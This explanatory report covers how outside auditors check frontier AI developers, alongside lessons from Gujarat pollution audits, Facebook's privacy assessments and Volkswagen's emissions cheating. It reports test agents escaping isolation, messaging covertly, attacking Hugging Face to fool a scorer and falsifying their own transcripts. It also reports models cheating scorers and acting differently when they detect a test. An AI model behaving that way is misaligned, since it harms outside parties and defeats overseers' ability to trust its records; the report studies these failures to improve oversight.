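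Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after that summer's incidents. Outside tests don't fully explain this response, because Anthropic found three of its incidents by searching its own records.

Preparing for an outside review by METR led Anthropic to find a fourth break-in before METR had examined anything. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did during a test, but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. The company noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to give to METR, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A transcript in that set contained a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to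 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Newer Claude models have behaved better in the UK institute's exercise, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the company's training improved them or the models noticed they were being tested. Research by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, makes the second explanation plausible. It found that models adapt their behavior to the person they think they are talking to, and are somewhat more cautious with employees of AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognized someone. A good retest result is therefore weaker evidence that the developer fixed the problem than it was for face-analysis software, which could not tell who was using it.

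### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025 Anthropic has published risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and several later ones. METR has generally accepted Anthropic's conclusions but criticized the arguments for them.

Some of this criticism changed the documents. METR reviewed a February 11, 2026 version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3, and METR (2026) expected it to update the public report to match.

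METR's review of another Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 might automate research, found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer as a negative one in a survey of how its staff used the model. METR also thought the survey was too small and too coarsely worded to reveal much about risk. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to revise the report. The miscounted answer would probably have stayed in the report without an outside reader, but correcting it didn't make the model any safer.

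In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its verdict on that part of the report two months later.

That verdict came on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, and if the methods would have found low risk either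 way, that finding is weak evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

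A company could accurately quote this review as an outside endorsement of its low-risk rating. But the endorsement is temporary, because it depends on the models' limits and Anthropic keeps building more capable models.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Two weeks later METR published evidence that those limits were receding quickly. Its staff had worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI research, since a company that uses its models to help build new ones could develop them faster than it can check their safety.

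Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate rests partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because earlier scores had understated the ability of Anthropic's models or the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals.

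METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, but stressed that this was a subjective guess. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the explanation, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

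Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

The work did expose a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. The public August report put the acceleration from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public wording was defensible, since the private version also described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low. But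 for nearly 12 weeks, that wording left readers with a more comfortable impression than the company's own staff had.

### Did METR cause Anthropic to declare its threshold met?

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet it. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed this threshold, although it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met.

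The timing suggests a connection, but Anthropic gave a different reason from METR's. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's finding was about existing models, so Anthropic would not have needed to cite future ones if it had simply accepted METR's argument.

Anthropic also had all of METR's data before METR did, along with private estimates from August that were already close to two. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anthropic would therefore probably have declared the threshold met within months, whatever METR published.

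METR may still have affected the date. Investors can sue over misleading statements, so a company about to sell shares has good reason to speak up when a well-informed outsider has just said it may have crossed a threshold. This is a guess about Anthropic's motives that only its internal records could confirm. If the guess is right, the pressure came from securities law as much as from the review.

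The declaration may also change less than the word "threshold" implies. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has complained that the current policy drops the company's earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The declaration would count as a harm-reducing effect of the review only if it led to something concrete, such as stronger security or a delayed model.

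### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR has also investigated an accident. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, work on its premises for six days in total. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page account on August 26, the same day the investigators published their 91-page report.

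The agents were working on a benchmark in which they had to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and while looking for ways to cheat, they discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem to have been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

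They also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. Developers and outside auditors both rely on such transcripts to find out what a model did.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run the company's models. The credits paid for AI agents to do much of the reading, because three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. The investigators warned that the agents were often unreliable. The model they used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Without OpenAI's help, an investigator would have had to pay for the model use and find another way to get the transcripts.

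The investigators clearly changed how OpenAI conducted the inquiry. The company had planned a single two-day visit. When the investigators raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had assembled the data, it invited them back. When they noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, it invited them again and gave them a fuller set. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that their assessment informed its own analysis.

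It is much less clear whether the investigators changed OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI's planned repairs and its own investigation process were outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI had also hired the security company CrowdStrike, the attack was public, and the victim was another company. Under that pressure, OpenAI would almost certainly have tightened its test environments without METR. The investigators' lasting contribution is probably knowledge that other developers can use, such as how agents that should be isolated can find one another.

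### Warnings that had little effect

In April 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had tried to cheat the scorer in roughly 1 to 2 percent of the test attempts METR reviewed. OpenAI released the model anyway, and the finding doesn't appear to have delayed the release. Releasing o3 may have been reasonable, since a model that cheats on a programming test does little damage. But OpenAI still hadn't solved the general problem 15 months later, when hundreds of agents attacked another company in pursuit of the same kind of goal.

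Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks that outsiders often have nothing firm to verify because companies seldom make standardized claims about risk that a test could prove false. Even good results on their behavior benchmarks may only reflect training for the benchmark. When a claim and the criticism of it are both vague, the developer can agree with the criticism and change nothing.

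The public record also makes outside testing look more effective than it is. Security testers usually keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it, since publishing it earlier would help attackers. As a result, nearly all published flaws have been fixed. Suppose testers report 20 flaws, the developer fixes 12, and the two sides publish 10 of those. Readers would see 10 flaws, all fixed, although the developer fixed only 60 percent of those reported. Most of the reported successes from 2025 come from the companies' own announcements, and the companies had an incentive to choose good examples.

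Testers also have reasons to be gentle. METR wrote that concern about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in after future accidents influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions in the Hugging Face report, though it stood by its conclusions. Few investigators admit to such pressure in print, and readers of other reports can't tell how much those testers felt.

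## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Auditors seem to report more problems when the company they examine can't choose or pay them. In an experiment with Indian factories, a package of reforms that stopped factories from doing either cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, and the dirtiest factories then polluted less. AI developers still choose most of their own auditors, and even evaluators who refuse their money depend on them for access to unreleased models. Copying the Indian reforms would be harder in AI, which has few developers and few qualified auditors.

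### How bad news costs an auditor business

An auditor has a financial reason to go easy on a company that can replace it. Suppose an auditing firm earns $2 million a year, including $100,000 from one developer, and finds a serious fault in that developer's system. If the firm reports the fault, it will lose the client. If it hides the fault, it has a 2 percent chance of being caught and losing all its clients. Counting one year's income, hiding the fault costs the firm $40,000 on average, while reporting it costs $100,000. But if a second inspector rechecked a fifth of the firm's audits and always caught hidden faults, hiding one would cost at least $400,000 on average.

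Probably few auditors make this calculation. Brundage and colleagues worry about unconscious bias as well as deliberate favors, and an honest auditor who gives a regular client the benefit of the doubt can do as much damage as a dishonest one. Even if no auditor changed a conclusion to please a client, companies could still hire the auditors with the easiest tests.

According to research that Raji and colleagues collected, car owners who can choose their emissions inspector pick lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to a station that has failed their car. Stations with more chances to sell other services were also more likely to pass cars that didn't meet the standard. Financial auditors did worse work when their clients seemed willing to buy other services from them later. But one study found that the hope of further sales didn't lower the quality of expert reports for companies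 facing takeovers.

A company can also influence an audit in ways other than paying the auditor. Raji and colleagues describe two hiring-software vendors that did this. Pymetrics helped decide which questions its auditors would ask, and HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and how the public learned the results. Paying those auditors from a neutral fund would not have solved either problem.

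### The ordinary audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when companies lose control over their auditors. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required plants likely to pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, then reported to the plant and the regulator.

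Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the system had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while measuring the pollution properly would have cost a typical textile plant's auditor about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

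### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that needed this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the ordinary one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants could not refuse them. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

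In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700. The average fee stayed at $900.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made secret backchecks at a sample of ordinary plants. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what a second inspector found.

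### Readings that stopped just short of the limit

The ordinary auditors' readings for airborne particles clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Of their readings, 73 percent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and only 7 percent were over it. In the backchecks at ordinary plants, only 19 percent of readings fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit.

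The backchecks did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if the clustering came from plants cleaning up only as far as the law required. The auditors also missed some very low readings, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
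| Backcheck particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors reported compliance than backchecks did, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The 80 percent figure comes from the last row. In backchecks at ordinary plants, about 56 of every 100 readings were within the legal limits, while auditors reported about 85. The reforms removed most of that gap, though auditors in the reformed system still reported too many readings just below the limit.

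Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at reformed plants than at ordinary ones, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research center, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

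The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the estimated effect, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to keep those readings, since the same plants had polluted heavily before.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The way the regulator enforced those limits probably explains this. When its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent, so an honest report was much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit.

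The auditors helped reduce pollution by giving better information to an agency that could shut a plant down. New York City's AI bias audits could become just as accurate without having the same effect, because an employer with a bad result doesn't have to change anything.

### Which reform deserves the credit?

Nobody knows which part of the package mattered most, because every reformed plant got all of it. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

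Duflo and colleagues also had reason to expect each part to work poorly alone. An auditor who is paid more but not supervised can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Backchecks do less good if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

Some evidence separately supports paying auditors for accuracy. The pollution reported by auditors in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the new pay began. Actual pollution was probably falling at the time, so the jump suggests more honest reporting. But the researchers had also shown auditors how the pay formula scored their first-year readings, and learning that their readings were being scored may itself have changed how they reported.

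The backchecks may also have had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck at an ordinary plant reported more accurately at ordinary plants afterward, apparently because they realized someone might check them there too. This evidence is more tentative because neither comparison was part of the randomized design.

The experiment therefore supports the whole package much better than it supports random assignment or pooled funding alone. A legislature that set up a fund to pay AI auditors but never checked their work would be adopting a policy the researchers didn't test.

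### What predicts how many violations auditors report

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions weeks earlier. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses the case to introduce a study of when such auditors report problems. The study covers 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for violations such as child labor, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits.

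Auditors found fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand buying its goods paid. They also found fewer when their team included someone who had audited the factory before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between good and bad factories can't explain these results. They also allowed for whether an audit was a factory's first, second or later one, since factories may improve between audits. They had no backchecks, so they couldn't tell how many violations each team missed. The finding about payment is also weaker than Gujarat's because the choice of who paid wasn't random. Buyers usually made that choice, though interviews suggested that it didn't depend on a factory's record.

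The results on training matter for the design of AI audits because removing a conflict of interest gives an auditor less reason to hide a fault but doesn't help them recognize one. A poorly trained auditor with no ties to the developer could miss more faults than an expert the developer hired.

### How AI auditors get their money

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors but bans fees that depend on the result. Auditors still face pressure to be lenient, because a developer that dislikes a report can pay the full fee and hire someone else the next year. In Europe, X replaced an auditor that had criticized it, although X's reasons aren't known. Gujarat's ordinary audit system limited repeat business and threatened auditors with decertification, but they still filed false reports.

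California's law lets developers hire a state-approved auditor or none. A June 2026 draft included conflicts of interest among the grounds for suspending an auditor, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Such a rule can remove an auditor who owns shares in a client, but it is less useful against the wish to keep a client, which every auditor on the state's list would have.

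Organizations that assess frontier models rely mostly on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR accepted only free computing credits from OpenAI for its Hugging Face investigation. Credits are a weaker temptation than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them. But a developer can stop giving them, so an evaluator that can't afford to run the company's models without them still depends on the company.

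Access to models may matter more than who chooses or pays the auditor. Developers take part in most evaluations voluntarily, so even a well-funded evaluator can lose early access to the next model. This would hurt some organizations more than others. According to a reply under Buck's post on risk assessment, Redwood Research doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, and losing them would be "by no means an existential threat". An organization that mainly tests unreleased models would depend on those relationships much more.

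In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework that would require independent evaluation of advanced models, including its own. It suggests government funding or a shared pool to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Such funding is closer to the Gujarat reforms than anything in Illinois's law. But the framework would have each developer "engage" a qualified evaluator, which seems to leave the choice with the developer, so evaluators would still need developers to pick them to get a share of the pool.

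Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, business customers and a levy on the industry, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how they work. Insurers would want to know about risks they might have to pay for, but not necessarily about harms their policies exclude. The factory audits offer some support for letting customers pay. A hospital that bought a medical chatbot would want an honest test of the chatbot's advice, but would have less reason to pay for testing whether the same model could help a criminal attack a bank.

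### Who would run the pool?

A pool needs an administrator to set fees, decide who qualifies and assign the work, and that administrator can also be biased. If the industry ran the pool, the largest developers could influence which auditors were admitted. A government might prefer lenient auditors for a company it considered a national champion, or strict ones for a company it disliked.

Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. J-PAL reports that since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. Plants now pay a fixed price for the audit themselves. A developer could similarly pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor, and the government wouldn't have to fund it.

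Neither organization gives figures on whether auditors kept reporting honestly after the change. This gap matters because the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that auditors and backcheckers might eventually collude.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors and let the central government set their fees. A separate agency will certify and discipline the auditors. But the rules also list audits that an auditor performs "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, and don't explain how that fits with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

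### Few auditors, and the wrong ones

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all qualified to take the same measurements. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Business groups opposing a California audit bill called the field "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but the field was so small that universal audits would probably soon run short of people.

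Some independence rules would also worsen the shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, which would temporarily exclude some of the few people who could do the work.

Random assignment could still be useful with only three or four qualified firms, because much of its value comes from the developer being unable to dismiss the auditor, which doesn't depend on how many firms qualify. If only one firm qualified, there would be no selection to randomize, but the developer also couldn't shop around.

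A harder problem is that AI auditors aren't interchangeable. Apollo specializes in deception by models, while SecureBio, another nonprofit, studies biological risks. A random draw could assign SecureBio to test a model for deception. Buck distinguishes producing facts from weighing evidence, and these probably take different skills too. An administrator could draw from a separate list for each kind of work, but some lists might contain only one or two names.

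Assigning a new auditor every year would also waste expertise. Testing a chimney takes a day, while an auditor may need months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is costly. But Short and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity also has drawbacks, and Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether forcing companies to change financial auditors improves the work. AI regulators could copy a compromise from American accounting law, which lets a company keep its audit firm but requires the partner who leads the audit to rotate.

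## What must an auditor be able to see and publish?

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) reported that Facebook's privacy controls were effective during a period when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million users. To avoid such mistakes, an auditor needs enough access to compare what a company says with what it does. Readers also need to know how much the auditor checked and what the company kept out of the published report. Recent agreements with AI developers have given some outsiders much better access, but the developers still control much of what those outsiders can publish.

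### Facebook's favorable assessments

In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had misled users about their privacy. Its order required the company to run a privacy program and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years.

In 2014 and 2015, Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, passed Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica. About 300,000 people had installed his personality quiz, which could also collect data about their friends. The Guardian reported on the transfer in December 2015. Facebook told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, and accepted written assurances that they had. All of this happened within the period covered by PwC's two assessments, February 2013 to February 2017. Both concluded that Facebook's controls gave reasonable assurance of protecting users' privacy.

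PwC based its opinion on a description of the privacy program that Facebook's managers had written. An assessor who works this way tests whether the described controls operate, and can overlook any danger the description leaves out. Facebook's rules barred developers from passing user data to companies like Cambridge Analytica, but the FTC later alleged that Facebook hadn't screened developers before giving them access and had only required them to agree to its rules. An assessor could have confirmed that every developer had agreed and concluded that the control worked as described, even though agreeing didn't stop Kogan from breaking the rules.

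Facebook received a $5 billion penalty in 2019 despite the favorable assessments. But they may have reassured the FTC for a while, since it received the second one in 2017 and announced its investigation only in March 2018, after newspapers had published much fuller accounts of the transfer.

The 2019 order required the assessor to collect and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers said. It also prohibited Facebook from misleading the assessor, let the FTC approve or remove the assessor, and required quarterly reports to a new privacy committee of the board. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. Facebook's parent company, Meta, disputed the FTC's wider case. The new assessor was a different firm examining a different program, so the stricter rules may not be the only reason it found more problems.

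### From a written policy to one that works

An auditor can check whether a policy exists, staff follow it, or it works. For example, a developer might promise to run a filter on every version of its chatbot, including internal ones, to stop anyone from getting help with a biological weapon.

The auditor can confirm that the policy exists just by reading it. To find out whether staff follow it, the auditor could pick 20 versions of the chatbot and check the records to see whether the filter was running on each. To find out whether the filter works, experts would have to try to get past it, as the UK AI Security Institute did with filters at OpenAI and Anthropic.

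A developer can pass one of these checks and fail another. The filter might run on all 20 versions and still miss a request disguised as a school assignment. Or it might block every attack the experts try but be missing from a version that 500 employees use.

The checks also require different kinds of access. Anyone can read a published policy, but checking whether staff follow it requires the developer's records. Testing whether a safeguard works takes technical skill and, for many safeguards, more access than an ordinary customer has.

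### What queries alone miss

The most limited access lets an auditor only send a model inputs and see its outputs. This can be enough to prove a fault exists. *Gender Shades*, for example, exposed bias in face-analysis software without examining its internal workings. Showing that a model has no serious faults is much harder with only this access.

Some faults can be so rare that an auditor is likely to miss them when testing at random. Suppose a chatbot gives a lethal answer once in every 100,000 conversations. An auditor who sends it 10,000 random questions has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing that answer. But if customers have 100 million conversations with the chatbot every day, about 1,000 of them will include a lethal answer.

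*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes other problems with audits that rely only on queries. The auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. This matters because someone who steals the model could run it without the filter. Queries also reveal little about why a fault occurs, which makes it harder to fix, and a model's own explanation of its answer can be wrong.

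Access to a model's internals, meaning the numbers it learned in training and the calculations it performs, lets an auditor search for faults more efficiently. A program can use those calculations to work out which changes to a question are most likely to produce a harmful answer. The auditor can also briefly retrain a copy of the model to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed to be gone comes back. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can allow such tests on its own secure machines, so it doesn't have to hand over the model.

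Their paper reviews technical research and doesn't measure how many more faults an audit with fuller access would find. Researchers still understand the internals of large models poorly, so some auditors might not learn much from examining them. But an auditor with access to the internals can also run every test that is possible with queries alone.

Training records and staff interviews can reveal problems that testing a model can't. Records can show that a developer trained a model on the auditor's test questions, and an engineer may mention that a safety monitor often breaks down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said of employees, "They tell you what you're missing", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

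When auditors get access also matters. Outsiders often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out much earlier in development. Apollo Research does this kind of testing and would benefit from wider access, but the dates of the attack support its argument.

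### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. A higher level means the auditor relied less on the company's unverified claims. It doesn't mean the company is safer, since a thorough audit could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the result can support |
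|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Conclusions about one system, mostly trusting the company's information |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Conclusions about one or more systems and the company's wider practices |
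| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model and anything else that worries the auditor | Much greater confidence about the whole company, including some protection against deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making | Confidence that the company is not hiding anything important |

They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would become practical in early to mid-2026, while the two highest levels still needed technical research.

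An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests to confirm that it ran them as described, and would ask staff how they make decisions in practice. This would address much of what went wrong at Facebook. But audits at the two lower levels are better at catching honest mistakes than fraud, because a company that wants to deceive an auditor can still falsify some of the evidence.

The levels also reflect how much of a company the auditor covers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead readers about the company. A developer might submit its well-protected public chatbot while its staff use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. It might turn on web browsing a week after the audit, or protect its public product well but leave the model itself easy to steal. In each case, a favorable report on the chatbot would remain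 accurate, but a court or customer would be wrong to treat it as a report on the company.

Recent reviews don't fit neatly into these levels. In its study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, METR had much of the access of an AAL-2 audit but addressed only one risk. An earlier METR review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, relied on a single document, which is less than AAL-1 requires. Someone who read only that METR had reviewed Anthropic could easily confuse the two reviews.

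### Volkswagen's predictable test

Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests for years because it knew what the tests looked like. Regulators ran cars on laboratory rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

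Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators ran their own tests and threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models.

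The researchers succeeded because they tested the cars under conditions that Volkswagen hadn't prepared for. More of the same laboratory tests would not have helped, since the cars would have passed every time. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

An AI auditor can make cheating harder by choosing tests without telling the developer and by examining records of how people actually use the model. Brundage and colleagues also suggest comparing statistical patterns in the audited and released models' answers to confirm that they are the same model. Keeping tests secret conflicts with openness, because other researchers can check a published test but developers can train for it. An auditor could avoid most of this problem by publishing the questions after each audit and writing new ones for the next.

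### What embedded assessors may see and publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Both had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

Anthropic went further than OpenAI on access. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had "employee-like access", and gave them office space and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors.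 Assessors are supposed to study that material and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

OpenAI chose four assessors in November and gave each of them a narrower job.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Anthropic can redact parts but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some of what its staff say |
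| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about models it uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some lessons |

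Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

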